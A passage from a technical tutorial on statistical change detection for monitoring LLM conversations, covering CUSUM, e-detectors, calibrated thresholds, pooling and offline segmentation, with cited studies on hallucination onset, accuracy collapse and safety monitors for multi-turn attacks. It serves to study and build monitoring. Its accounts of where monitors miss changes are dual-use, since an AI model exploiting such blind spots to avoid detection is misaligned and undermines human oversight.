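Gary Lorden proved this in 1971 and showed that CUSUM approaches the bound as the ARL grows, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024). In the running example, $D = (4-2)^2/(2 \times 0.5) = 4$ nats per turn. For an ARL of 1,000, the CUSUM threshold is $h = \ln 1{,}000 = 6.9$ and the minimum delay is about $6.9/4 = 1.7$ turns.

With delays this short, the bound is only a rough guide, and even the way of counting matters. Lorden counted an alarm at the change point as a delay of one turn, so the alarm at turn 15 has a delay of three turns by Lorden's count and two by the usual one.

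The threshold grows with the logarithm of the ARL, so a much higher ARL adds little delay when the change is large. Raising the ARL tenfold adds 2.3 nats to the threshold, which is about 0.6 turns of delay in the running example.

Uncertainty about the normal regime can add more delay. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) shows that $D$ must then be the divergence from whichever possible normal distribution is closest to the new one. Suppose the normal mean could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5. The closest possible mean is 2.5, so $D$ falls to 2.25 and the minimum delay rises to 3.1 turns.

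If the detector has to learn the old regime from the same conversation, it also needs enough normal turns before the change. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, point out that a change at the start looks exactly like no change. Their delay guarantees assume that the number of turns before the change is much larger than $\ln \text{ARL}$. In the running example, only 12 turns precede the change, and $\ln \text{ARL}$ is 6.9.

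Real detectors can be far slower than the bound. Itkin found this with detectors for the first hallucinated token (the onset) in a single reply. At 3.5 nats per token and an ARL of 100 tokens, the bound on the delay was $\ln 100/3.5 = 1.3$ tokens. Itkin measured the ARL on hallucination-free texts joined end to end.

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
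| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The average hallucinated passage lasts about 11 tokens, so even the fastest detector typically raises its alarm as the passage ends.

The bound is probably too optimistic here, which accounts for part of the gap. Neighboring tokens share information, so each adds less than 3.5 nats. The estimate also includes differences in the spread of the features, which a running sum of one score hardly uses.

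The ARL of 100 is also lenient, because the average text has about 120 tokens. If false alarms came at a steady rate of one per 100 tokens, about 70% of clean texts would trigger one. Itkin notes that limiting false alarms to 1% of texts would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens. A stricter setting can even help a detector catch more hallucinations. When Itkin raised the ARL from 100 to 200, the share caught by the CUSUM version rose from 24% to 32%, probably because fewer false alarms came before the hallucination began.

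### False alarms when changes are rare

Even when the false-alarm rate is low, most alarms can be false. Suppose an operator monitors 100,000 conversations of 20 turns each, using a detector with an ARL of 1,000 turns. Over those two million turns, the detector will raise about 2,000 false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a real change and the detector catches 80% of them, it will raise 80 true alarms. A reviewer would then read 26 flagged conversations, on average, to find one real change.

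| ARL | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Minimum delay in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 80 | 4% | 1.7 turns |
| 25,000 | 80 | 80 | 50% | 2.5 turns |
| 100,000 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 2.9 turns |

The table uses an assumed detection rate of 80% even at the stricter settings, which is plausible only if the changes are large. In the running example, the CUSUM reaches 12 at turn 15, which is above all three thresholds (6.9, 10.1 and 11.5). With a subtler change, the conversation might end before the CUSUM reached the higher thresholds.

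The same detector looks much better in a test where changes are common. If 5% of the conversations contained a change, an ARL of 1,000 would give about 4,000 true alarms and 1,900 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be true. The share of true alarms in such a test is therefore a poor guide to the share in ordinary use.

### Why repeated testing fails

Running an ordinary significance test after each turn and raising an alarm when $p < 0.05$ produces too many false alarms, because the 5% error rate applies to a single test. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$. If each test uses all the scores so far, the tests overlap and the chance is about 25%, still five times the intended rate. *Who Drifted* (2026) found that a rolling test raised false alarms on at least two-thirds of streams without drift.

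If the maximum length of a conversation is known, the analyst can set the level for each test by dividing the acceptable false-alarm probability by the maximum number of turns. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) shows that testing at level $\alpha$ keeps the false-alarm probability through turn $m$ at or below $m\alpha$, even if the tests depend on one another. Testing at 0.25% therefore limits the false-alarm probability to 5% over 20 turns. But longer conversations require a stricter level, and the analyst has to choose the maximum length in advance.

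### E-processes

An e-process needs no such limit. It is a running measure $E_t \ge 0$ of the evidence against "no change" that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\infty[E_\sigma] \le 1$$

for every rule $\sigma$ for when to stop, as long as the rule uses only what has happened so far. One can think of $E_t$ as a gambler's money. The gambler starts with 1 and bets that the behavior has changed, at odds that are at best fair if it hasn't. No stopping rule can then make the expected amount exceed 1.

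Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on false alarms:

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $1/\alpha$. If this happens with probability $q$, the expected amount at the end is at least $q/\alpha$. This expectation can't exceed 1, so $q \le \alpha$. An analyst who raises an alarm at $E_t \ge 20$ therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long the conversation lasts and however often the analyst checks it.

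The likelihood ratio of the whole conversation is an e-process:

$$E_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{p_1(y_i)}{p_0(y_i)}.$$

Each factor averages exactly 1 when the scores come from $p_0$. With conditional densities, the same holds for scores that depend on earlier ones.

But this test compares "changed from turn 1" with "never changed", so it has the same weakness as a CUSUM that never resets to zero. In the running example, it loses 48 nats before the change and gains only 32 after it, so $E_{20} = e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth. The new regime would have to last about five more turns for $E_t$ to reach 20.

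### Restarting the evidence

*E-detectors*, by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, solves this problem by starting a new e-process at every turn. Let $E_t^{(j)}$ be the evidence at turn $t$ from the e-process that started at turn $j$. The Shiryaev–Roberts version adds them up:

$$M_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} E_t^{(j)}.$$

In the gambling picture, the gambler puts in one new unit every turn. If nothing has changed, the expected total $M_\sigma$ when the gambler stops at turn $\sigma$ is at most the expected number of turns, so $\mathbb{E}_\infty[M_\sigma] \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[\sigma]$. This inequality defines an e-detector. If the alarm comes at the first turn $\tau$ when $M_t$ reaches $A$, then $A \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau]$, so the ARL is at least $A$.

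The losses from turns 1 to 12 no longer matter, because the e-process that starts at turn 13 gains 12 nats by turn 15 and a threshold of 1,000 requires only 6.9. A CUSUM version uses the largest e-process instead of the sum and has the same guarantee. At the same threshold, the sum raises an alarm no later than the maximum.

What e-detectors guarantee is an ARL. Unlike Ville's inequality, this doesn't limit the chance that a false alarm ever occurs, and in an endless normal conversation one may be certain. For conversations of limited length, however, Ramdas derives a useful bound from the same inequality:

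$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\tau \le T) \le T/A.$$

With $A = 1{,}000$, at most 2% of normal 20-turn conversations cause a false alarm, and with $A = 400$, at most 5% do. An ARL of 1,000 obtained in some other way does not guarantee this, as the example of alarms at turns 1 and 1,999 shows. If conversations vary in length, the average length can replace $T$. The bound still holds if users decide when to leave based on the conversation, provided the e-detector stays valid given all the information they use to decide.

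The bound also limits how well an e-detector can catch a change at turn 1. In one of Ramdas's examples, the mean rises by one standard deviation and the ARL is 100. At the first observation, an e-detector can raise a false alarm at most 1% of the time and catch an immediate change at most 9% of the time. Allowing a 10% false-alarm chance at that observation raises the detection rate to 39%. The later thresholds must then be stricter to keep the ARL at 100, and the worst-case average delay rises from 10.8 to 11.5 observations. An analyst who expects a change at the start may accept the longer delay.

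To limit false alarms over a conversation of any length, *E-detectors* suggests giving the e-processes smaller starting values that add up to at most 1. For example, the one that starts at turn $j$ could begin at $1/(j(j+1))$. With an alarm threshold of 20, the total false-alarm probability is then at most 5%. However, later changes take longer to detect. The e-process that starts at turn 13 begins at 1/182 and has to gain 8.2 nats to reach the threshold, and the one that starts at turn 1,000 has to gain 16.8 nats.

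All these guarantees assume that the analyst can describe normal behavior well enough to construct an e-process. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, replace that description with a set of $m$ normal examples $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$. Before each new observation $X_t$, the detector chooses a function $f_t$ that it expects to be higher after the change. It then computes

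$$r_t = f_t(X_t) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_t(Z_i), \qquad M_t = (1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda r_t),$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. The choice of $f_t$ can use all the earlier observations but not the normal examples, so the detector can learn what to look for as it goes. The ARL guarantee is exact only in the limit of large $m$, but 30 examples were enough in the experiments.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues raised the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance from 52% to 88%. One version of their detector, which used yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model, ended up using questions about ambiance. It detected the change only slightly more slowly than a detector given the true direction of the change. On clinical notes written by AI before and after a model update, a version based on embeddings was faster than the one based on questions, probably because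 the update had changed the notes' whole structure.

The theory assumes independent observations, and the experiments used separate documents. The method is therefore suited to detecting the effects of a model update across many conversations. Within a single 20-turn conversation, the replies depend on one another, and there may be too few to learn from.

### Thresholds from complete conversations

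Another approach needs no statistical model of the scores. The analyst runs the detector on complete normal conversations, records its highest value in each, and sets the threshold so that only a small share of these values reach it. Replies within a conversation can depend on one another in any way, because the method treats each conversation as a single observation. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, stress that only the conversations have to be exchangeable (equally likely in any order), not the turns within them. They apply the same idea to conversations with attacks to limit missed attacks instead of false alarms.

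*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) combines this calibration with a likelihood ratio to predict, while an AI agent is still working, that its final answer will be wrong. A verifier model scores each step, and a classifier estimates how much more probable the scores so far are in failed runs than in successful ones. Because the failed runs can include some that went wrong late, good early scores need not count as heavily against failure as they do in the test that assumes a change at turn 1. However, the method does not look for a change point, so a run that was bad from the first step also counts as a failure.

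If the estimated ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would supply the threshold. Because it isn't, Sadhuka and colleagues take the threshold from the highest values in successful runs they had set aside. They add a margin for the chance that these runs are unrepresentative. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they compared methods with the false-alarm limit at 40%:

| Method | False alarms | Failed runs caught |
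|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score, uncalibrated | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |
| Raw verifier score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The calibrated methods stayed within the false-alarm limit. The last row does not prove that the raw score is worse, because that method also raised far fewer false alarms than the limit allowed. A limit of 40% is much too high for a chatbot, where most conversations are normal.

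Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether the likelihood ratio is necessary. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. They choose the threshold from $n$ safe conversations. If $k$ of these would cause an alarm, the simpler of their two rules requires

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the false-alarm limit. With 199 conversations and a limit of 5%, at most nine may cause an alarm. This controls the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter rule controls it for all but a small share of them.

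One comparison of the fixed threshold with E-valuator used math problems and conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave. On the math problems, the stricter threshold rule caught about as many failures as E-valuator with its calibrated threshold. On the multi-turn attacks, E-valuator caught the most failures. The fixed threshold raised alarms earlier on average in both tests, but each method's average delay covers only the failures it caught. E-valuator's average may be longer partly because it includes difficult cases that the fixed threshold missed.

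The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. At a false-alarm limit of 30%, monitors caught over 90% of wrong answers when a specialized model scored each step of the math solutions, but about 50% when the score was the solving model's own word probabilities. A fixed threshold is a sensible first choice for an analyst who has a good score and a few hundred normal conversations. Its main weakness is that it ignores how normal scores change with the turn number. Standardized residuals can partly correct this.

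### Held-out conversations and simulation

The same calibration works for CUSUM or any other detector. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tries a range of thresholds on dialogues without a change and keeps the most sensitive one whose false-alarm rate stays within the limit. It does not use dialogues with a change to choose the threshold, because the analyst could then pick one that happens to suit the test cases.

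The calibration conversations should resemble future ones in length, topic and users, and somebody should check that they are normal. Unnoticed changes in them, like those in the potassium study, would make the threshold too high.

Setting a very low false-alarm rate requires many normal conversations. In the earlier deployment example, the operator needs a false-alarm rate of 0.08% per conversation for half the alarms to be true. Schirmer and colleagues' simpler rule then requires at least 1,249 normal conversations, none of which may cause an alarm. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.08%, the operator needs about 3,700 normal conversations without an alarm.

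Simulation can produce as many conversations as needed, but it requires a model of the normal scores. For the Gaussian model of the running example, the true ARL at $h = 6.9$ is more than 5,000, and a threshold of about 5.2 is enough for an ARL of 1,000. The formula $h = \ln \text{ARL}$ therefore gives a higher threshold than necessary if the model is correct. If replies depend on one another and the simulation treats them as independent, the threshold will usually be too low.

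The simulation should also repeat any estimation the detector performs. If the detector estimates the normal mean from eight early turns and the estimate is one standard error (0.25 points) too low, the CUSUM increment averages −3 instead of −4 in the normal regime. The ARL at $h = 6.9$ then falls from more than 5,000 to below 1,000. *Controlling the EWMA S^2 control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) found that smaller reference samples make very early false alarms more likely, and widens the limits to compensate. For a conversation, the analyst can draw a new reference period in every simulated run and choose the threshold based on the share of runs with a false alarm before the last turn.

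## How small a change one conversation can reveal

A low false-alarm rate requires a high threshold, which the evidence may not reach before the conversation ends. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Ali Şenol shows how serious this problem is by running calibrated detectors on 100-turn conversations with a known correct answer at every turn.

### The test conversations

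In each conversation, the user keeps track of a budget, the stock in several warehouses, the liquids in laboratory containers or the milestones of a project. Every message reports new events, such as a delivery or a correction, and asks one question about the current state. A program computes the correct answer.

Şenol varied the difficulty in 12 steps, for instance by adding events or distracting sentences. Tests on single questions showed which steps were easy, medium and hard for each model. "Easy" meant an accuracy of 75% to 92%, and "hard" meant 35% to 65%. Of the five schedules, two kept the difficulty constant, one at easy and one at hard. The third rose from easy to hard in two stages, at turns 34 and 68. The fourth jumped from easy to hard at turn 51, and the fifth went from easy to hard at turn 34 and back at turn 67.

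GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through two versions of 30 conversations, six per schedule. With *full history*, the model received the whole transcript, including its own earlier answers, right or wrong. With a *verified summary*, it received only the latest message and the program's correct summary of the situation just before that message. Suppose 40 crates reach a warehouse at turn 7, and the user asks at turn 8 how many crates the warehouse holds. With full history, the model has to work out the total from the transcript, but with a verified summary, the total is already in the summary.

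Besides accuracy, Şenol measured three properties that can be measured without knowing the correct answer. *Consistency* is how often repeated answers to the same question agree, *coherence* is the absence of contradictions between consecutive reasoning steps, and *stability* is how similar the reasoning texts are across repeats. Consistency and stability were complete only for GPT-4o-mini.

The five detectors were CUSUM, Page–Hinkley, EWMA, DDM (which signals when the error rate rises well above its lowest value so far) and ADWIN (which compares the older and newer parts of an adjustable window). Each ran on the average of the last 20 scores. Their thresholds were set on the constant-difficulty conversations to keep the false-alarm rate within 5%. An alarm counted as a detection if it came at the scheduled change or within the next 33 turns. It counted as an early warning only if it also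 came before the alarm on accuracy itself and the result held across models.

### Accuracy collapsed while the answers stayed coherent

With full history, all three models lost most of their accuracy within about twenty turns:

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Verified summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
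| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

When the questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was still only 0.10 to 0.14 with full history, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary, so harder questions did not cause the low accuracy.

The summary shortens the text, removes the model's earlier replies and supplies the correct state, so this comparison can't show which of these matters most. In a separate experiment on 48 short math problems, Şenol removed only the model's earlier replies, and GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 69% to 90%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum and planted wrong answers in the history. The more wrong answers they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Early mistakes probably contributed to the collapse in the long conversations too.

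The collapse in accuracy barely showed in the other scores. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 in the first five turns to 0.08 in the last twenty, while its coherence fell from 0.54 to 0.47 and its stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Consistency fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but most of that drop came long after the collapse, and between turns 6 and 15 consistency rose while accuracy halved. A model with the wrong stock figure can reason from it without contradicting itself and get the same wrong answer every time.

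### When the decline starts at turn 1

The collapse left no normal turns for a reference period. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy averaged only about 0.34 over the first 20 turns.

The decline in accuracy also made the calibration unreliable. The constant-difficulty conversations were meant to show how the scores behave when nothing changes, but accuracy collapsed in them too. A threshold that raises no alarm in 95% of those conversations will usually miss the same collapse elsewhere. In most setups, Şenol found no accuracy threshold that met the 5% limit on false alarms. With the other scores, the detectors caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes.

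A baseline from outside the conversation would avoid both problems. Suppose single-question tests show a normal accuracy of 0.8. In a CUSUM designed to detect a fall to 0.1, a wrong answer adds $\ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.5$ and a right one subtracts 2.1. Once accuracy has fallen to 0.1, the sum grows by about 1.15 per turn on average, so it takes about seven turns to reach $\ln 2{,}000 = 7.6$, a threshold that limits false alarms to about 5% of normal 100-turn conversations. This collapse is therefore easy to detect when the answers can be checked, but a deployed system usually can't check them, and the scores that can be computed without the correct answers hardly moved.

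The verified summary prevents the collapse and leaves only the scheduled changes, so it tests the detectors more fairly. Şenol developed rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to the other two models. CUSUM on average accuracy caught the change in 6 of 18 conversations for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A threshold on coherence raised alarms in 11 of the 18 for Llama and 16 of the 18 for Gemma, but it also raised alarms in conversations with constant difficulty, 6 of 12 for Llama and 3 of 12 for Gemma.

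The monitor's design caused part of the failure. It needed 20 scores to compute its first average and then skipped the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, six turns after the first scheduled change. In a later check, Şenol ran CUSUM on individual scores, with turns 1 to 30 as the reference period. Using accuracy scores, it now caught 13 to 15 of the 18 changes per model, but for Llama it also raised alarms in 3 of the 12 constant-difficulty conversations. Using coherence scores, it caught only 5 to 8 changes per model. Where both scores triggered an alarm, the coherence alarm came first in three of five conversations for GPT-4o-mini, neither of two for Llama and one of seven for Gemma.

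### The smallest detectable drop

A well-designed monitor can still miss a change if there are too few turns. Şenol derives this limit for a simple rule that raises an alarm when average accuracy falls below a threshold $k$. Let accuracy be $p_0$ before the change and $p_1 = p_0 - \delta$ after it. The average covers $W$ turns from each of $m$ conversations, or $n = mW$ answers. If the answers are independent, the average is approximately normal with mean $p_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$.

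Write $z_q$ for the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$. To keep the false-alarm probability at $\alpha$, the threshold has to be

$$k = p_0 - \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

To detect the drop with probability at least $\beta$, the threshold must also be at least $z_\beta$ standard deviations above the new mean, so $k - p_1 \ge z_\beta\,\sigma_1/\sqrt{n}$. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

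$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_\beta\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{mW}}.$$

With an accuracy of 0.8, a window of 20 turns, a 5% false-alarm probability and an 80% chance of detection, $z_{1-\alpha} = 1.645$, $z_\beta = 0.84$ and $\sigma_0 = 0.4$. Because $\sigma_1$ depends on $\delta$, the analyst has to find $\delta$ by trial. For one conversation, the solution is $\delta = 0.24$, which lowers accuracy to 0.56. Then $\sigma_1$ is 0.50, and the right-hand side is $(0.66 + 0.42)/4.47 = 0.24$.

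That limit applies to a single test at one turn. A monitor that tests after every turn from 34 to 100 runs 67 tests. If it divides the 5% equally among them, $z_{1-\alpha}$ rises to about 3.2, and the drop has to be larger. Şenol also simulated the detectors on artificial sequences of right and wrong answers in which accuracy dropped from 0.8 at turn 34 or 51, and recorded how large the drop had to be for the detectors to catch it within 33 turns 80% of the time.

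| Conversations pooled | Formula, one test | Formula, 67 tests | Simulated detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | about 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The scheduled changes in the real conversations lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3, so the detectors were unlikely to catch them in a single conversation.

The simulated detectors probably need larger drops than the formula suggests because their windows mix old and new answers for the first 20 turns after a change. Their thresholds also came from only 12 normal sequences. One false alarm in 12 sequences is a rate of 8%, so a 5% limit allows none, and the threshold has to be above the most extreme value in all 12.

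The normal approximation also usually understates the uncertainty in small tests, especially when questions come in related groups, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows. With 20 answers, the formula's threshold is 0.653, so 13 or fewer correct answers would trigger an alarm. At an accuracy of 0.8, the exact probability of that is 8.7%. Requiring 12 or fewer lowers this to 3.2% but raises the smallest detectable drop from 0.24 to about 0.27.

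Dependence between turns matters more. If 60% of any deviation carries over to the next turn, 20 answers contain about as much information as five or six independent ones, and the smallest drop a single test can detect rises to about 0.45.

The change in the running example is much easier to detect because it is large relative to the noise. The scores rise by 2.8 standard deviations, whereas a fall in accuracy from 0.8 to 0.56 is only 0.6 standard deviations, and even a fall to zero would be only two. By the same formula, the smallest rise that one test on four scores can detect in the example is 0.9 points, less than half the actual change. Graded scores can therefore reveal much more in a short conversation than right and wrong answers can.

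Sampling several replies at each turn also reduces the noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example that compares two models on a fixed set of questions. Sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference between them from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

### Pooling conversations

If the same change affects many conversations at the same turn, averaging across $m$ of them shrinks the smallest detectable drop roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Pooling also shortens the detection delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews methods for monitoring many series at once, where the minimum delay is again about $\ln \text{ARL}/D$. If the conversations are independent and change together, their information per turn adds up, so $mD$ replaces $D$ in that formula.

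For a fall in accuracy from 0.8 to 0.7, $D$ is 0.028 nats. With an ARL of 2,000 turns, the minimum delay is about 270 turns for one conversation, 45 turns for six conversations and 15 turns for 18 conversations. A single 100-turn conversation would usually end long before even an ideal detector raised an alarm.

Şenol tried pooling on the conversations with verified summaries. CUSUM on the average accuracy of six conversations detected the change in all three changing schedules, for both Llama and Gemma. But each model had only two normal groups to check for false alarms, and one of the four, a Gemma group, caused a false alarm.

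Two clean groups prove very little. If the true false-alarm rate is $q$, the chance of seeing no alarm in $n$ independent normal streams is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a detector raises no alarms on clean streams, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its false-alarm rate is 0.78 for two streams and 0.22 for twelve. It takes 59 clean streams without an alarm to bring the bound below 5%. The usual normal approximation fails here because, with no alarms, it estimates a false-alarm rate of exactly zero with a standard error of zero, however many streams were tested.

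A pooled alarm also doesn't show which conversation changed. Average accuracy across six conversations falls by 0.1 if all six get worse by 0.1, but also if one gets worse by 0.6 and the rest stay the same. With more conversations, the alarm can miss a change in one of them. A drop of 0.5 in one of 18 lowers the average by less than 0.03, which is too little to detect.

Adding up a separate CUSUM for each conversation keeps normal replies in one from canceling the evidence in another. Halme and Koivunen note that this works even if the changes come at different times. They compared several methods on 100 simulated series. Those designed for changes in a few series detected a change fastest when only one series changed, but lost this advantage as more series changed. Finding out which conversation changed still requires testing each one separately. If 18 conversations share the 5% false-alarm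 limit over 67 turns, the smallest detectable drop in each is about 0.44, slightly larger than for one conversation monitored alone.

Pooling works best for finding a common cause, such as a model update or a difficult stage that every user reaches. It requires aligning the conversations by date for an update and by turn for a difficult stage.

### No signal or too few turns?

A detector can fail because the score carries no useful information about the change or because there are too few turns to detect it. More conversations help only in the second case. Şenol's results include both cases. Accuracy clearly fell when the questions got harder, and pooling conversations made the fall detectable. Stability rose during the collapse, even when averaged over 30 conversations, so a detector designed to find a fall in stability would fail with any amount of data.

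Before choosing a detector, an analyst can average the score over many conversations that contain a known change. If the average doesn't move, a more sensitive detector won't help. If it moves slightly, the formula for the smallest detectable drop can be used to estimate how many turns or conversations are needed. The timing of the move also matters. Consistency fell in the long conversations, but too late to serve as a warning.

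De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, compared monitors for one failure, in which a model gets stuck in a repetitive loop within a single reply. They set each monitor to raise alarms in at most 5% of healthy replies in a calibration set. Monitors based on simple measures of repetition or of the model's confidence warned before the loop hardly more often than randomly placed alarms. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations warned before most loops in two of three models, typically 137 to 232 tokens ahead.

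The random alarms are a useful comparison for conversations too, because if most changes come late, a detector that goes off at arbitrary turns will often be "early" by luck.

### Other models and other signals

The collapse may be less severe in stronger models. Şenol had to choose models that answered neither too many nor too few questions correctly, and the newer Gemma 4 31B was too accurate even at the highest difficulty. Sinha and colleagues found that wrong answers in the history did not affect Qwen3 models that reason before they answer.

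*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, kept following a rule the user set at the start, such as always answering in three bullet points. On average, 90.9% of replies at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12 followed the rule and also did what the user asked. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro got clearly worse, by 10 percentage points. A single conversation would rarely reveal a loss of that size.

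Newer models still have trouble when information arrives piece by piece. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on tasks in math, code, databases and tool use. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the whole task came in one message and 55.4% when it was spread over several. The study scored only the final reply, so its results don't show whether accuracy fell suddenly or gradually.

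The statistical limits apply to any model, but coherence and stability may fail as warning signs only in tasks like Şenol's. A model can stay coherent while being wrong about a stock level, whereas a model that drops a persona may change its wording at once. Şenol ran the single-score CUSUM check after seeing the main results, so it needs to be repeated on new conversations.

Token entropy, which Şenol did not test, measures how uncertain a model is about each next word. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) averages it over each reply. When the average rises sharply from one turn to the next, the model rewrites the user's messages as a single prompt and starts afresh. On a tool-use task with Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for restarts at fixed intervals and 4.5 for random ones, and it needed fewer restarts than either. The timing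 of the entropy spikes therefore seems to carry some information. But these accuracy gains don't show how often entropy also spikes in conversations that are going well, which an analyst needs to know before using it to raise alarms.

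## Locating changes in a finished transcript

The online detectors in the running example raised their alarm at turn 15, after three scores from the new regime. An offline method works on the finished transcript, so it can use all eight scores from that regime. It can also search for several changes at once, such as the start and end of an excursion.

### Misfit plus a penalty

The usual approach cuts the transcript into segments and measures how badly one constant level fits each of them. More segments always fit at least as well, so every extra change point has to carry a penalty. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, write the total cost of a segmentation with $m$ change points as

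$$\sum_{j=1}^{m+1} C(y_{\tau_{j-1}+1}, \dots, y_{\tau_j}) + \beta m.$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the last turn of segment $j$ (so the next regime starts at $\tau_j + 1$), with $\tau_0 = 0$ and $\tau_{m+1} = T$. The function $C$ measures misfit within a segment, and $\beta$ is the penalty. For changes in the mean of Gaussian scores with known variance, $C$ is the sum of squared deviations from the segment's mean, divided by the variance.

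In the running example, the squared deviations from the overall mean of 2.8 add up to 29.2. With a change at turn 13, they add up to 10. Dividing the difference by the variance of 0.5 gives an improvement in fit of 38.4. A common penalty, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), is $p \ln T$, where $p$ is the number of parameters that each change adds. Here $p = 2$, for the location and the new mean, so the penalty is $2 \ln 20 = 6.0$, well below the improvement, and the change is kept. Any further single split would improve the fit by at most about 1.3, which is less than the penalty.

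The penalty determines how many changes the method reports:

| Penalty per change | Reported change points |
|---|---|
| Above 38.4 | None |
| 2 to 38.4 | Turn 13 |
| 1.7 to 2 | Turns 13, 15 and 19 |
| 0 | 17 change points, one wherever the score differs from the previous one |

A very wide range of penalties gives a single change at turn 13, which is reassuring. The analyst should trust a result less if it changes when the penalty moves by a third.

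With a different $C$, the same method can find changes in variability. For $C$, Killick and colleagues use twice the negative log-likelihood, with a separate variance in each segment. Whole-number judge scores cause a problem if each segment also has its own mean. Turns 4 and 5 of the example both score 2, so a segment containing only those turns has an estimated variance of zero and an infinitely good fit. A minimum variance or a longer minimum segment prevents this.

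### Searching for the best segmentation

*Binary segmentation* is the simplest search. It finds the best single split, keeps it if it lowers the total cost by more than the penalty, and repeats the search within each part. Its running time is proportional to about $n \log n$ for $n$ scores, but it may miss the segmentation with the lowest total cost.

Binary segmentation can miss an excursion, in which the score shifts and later returns to its earlier level. Suppose the expected score is 2 for eight turns, 4 for the next four, and 2 again for the last eight. Ignoring noise, the best single split improves the fit by only 4.3, which is less than the penalty of 6.0, so binary segmentation stops without reporting a change. Splitting at both changes improves the fit by 25.6, more than twice the penalty.

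*Optimal partitioning* finds the best combination by dynamic programming, which builds the solution for a long series from the solutions for shorter ones. Let $F(s)$ be the lowest cost for the first $s$ scores, with $F(0) = -\beta$ so that the first segment carries no penalty. Then

$$F(s) = \min_{0 \le t < s}\left[F(t) + C(y_{t+1},\dots,y_s) + \beta\right].$$

The method tries every earlier turn $t$ as the end of the previous segment and looks up the lowest objective value up to that point. It always finds the overall minimum, in time proportional to $n^2$ for a transcript of $n$ turns.

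PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), the algorithm Killick and colleagues introduced, gives the same answer but discards values of $t$ that can no longer matter. If splitting a segment never increases its misfit, PELT can drop $t$ as soon as

$$F(t) + C(y_{t+1},\dots,y_s) \ge F(s).$$

From then on, starting a new segment after turn $s$ will never give a higher total cost than continuing the one that began after turn $t$. In the running example, $t = 0$ means no change so far. At turn 15 the left side is $35.2 - 6.0 = 29.2$ and the right side is 22.0, so PELT drops $t = 0$ from the candidates.

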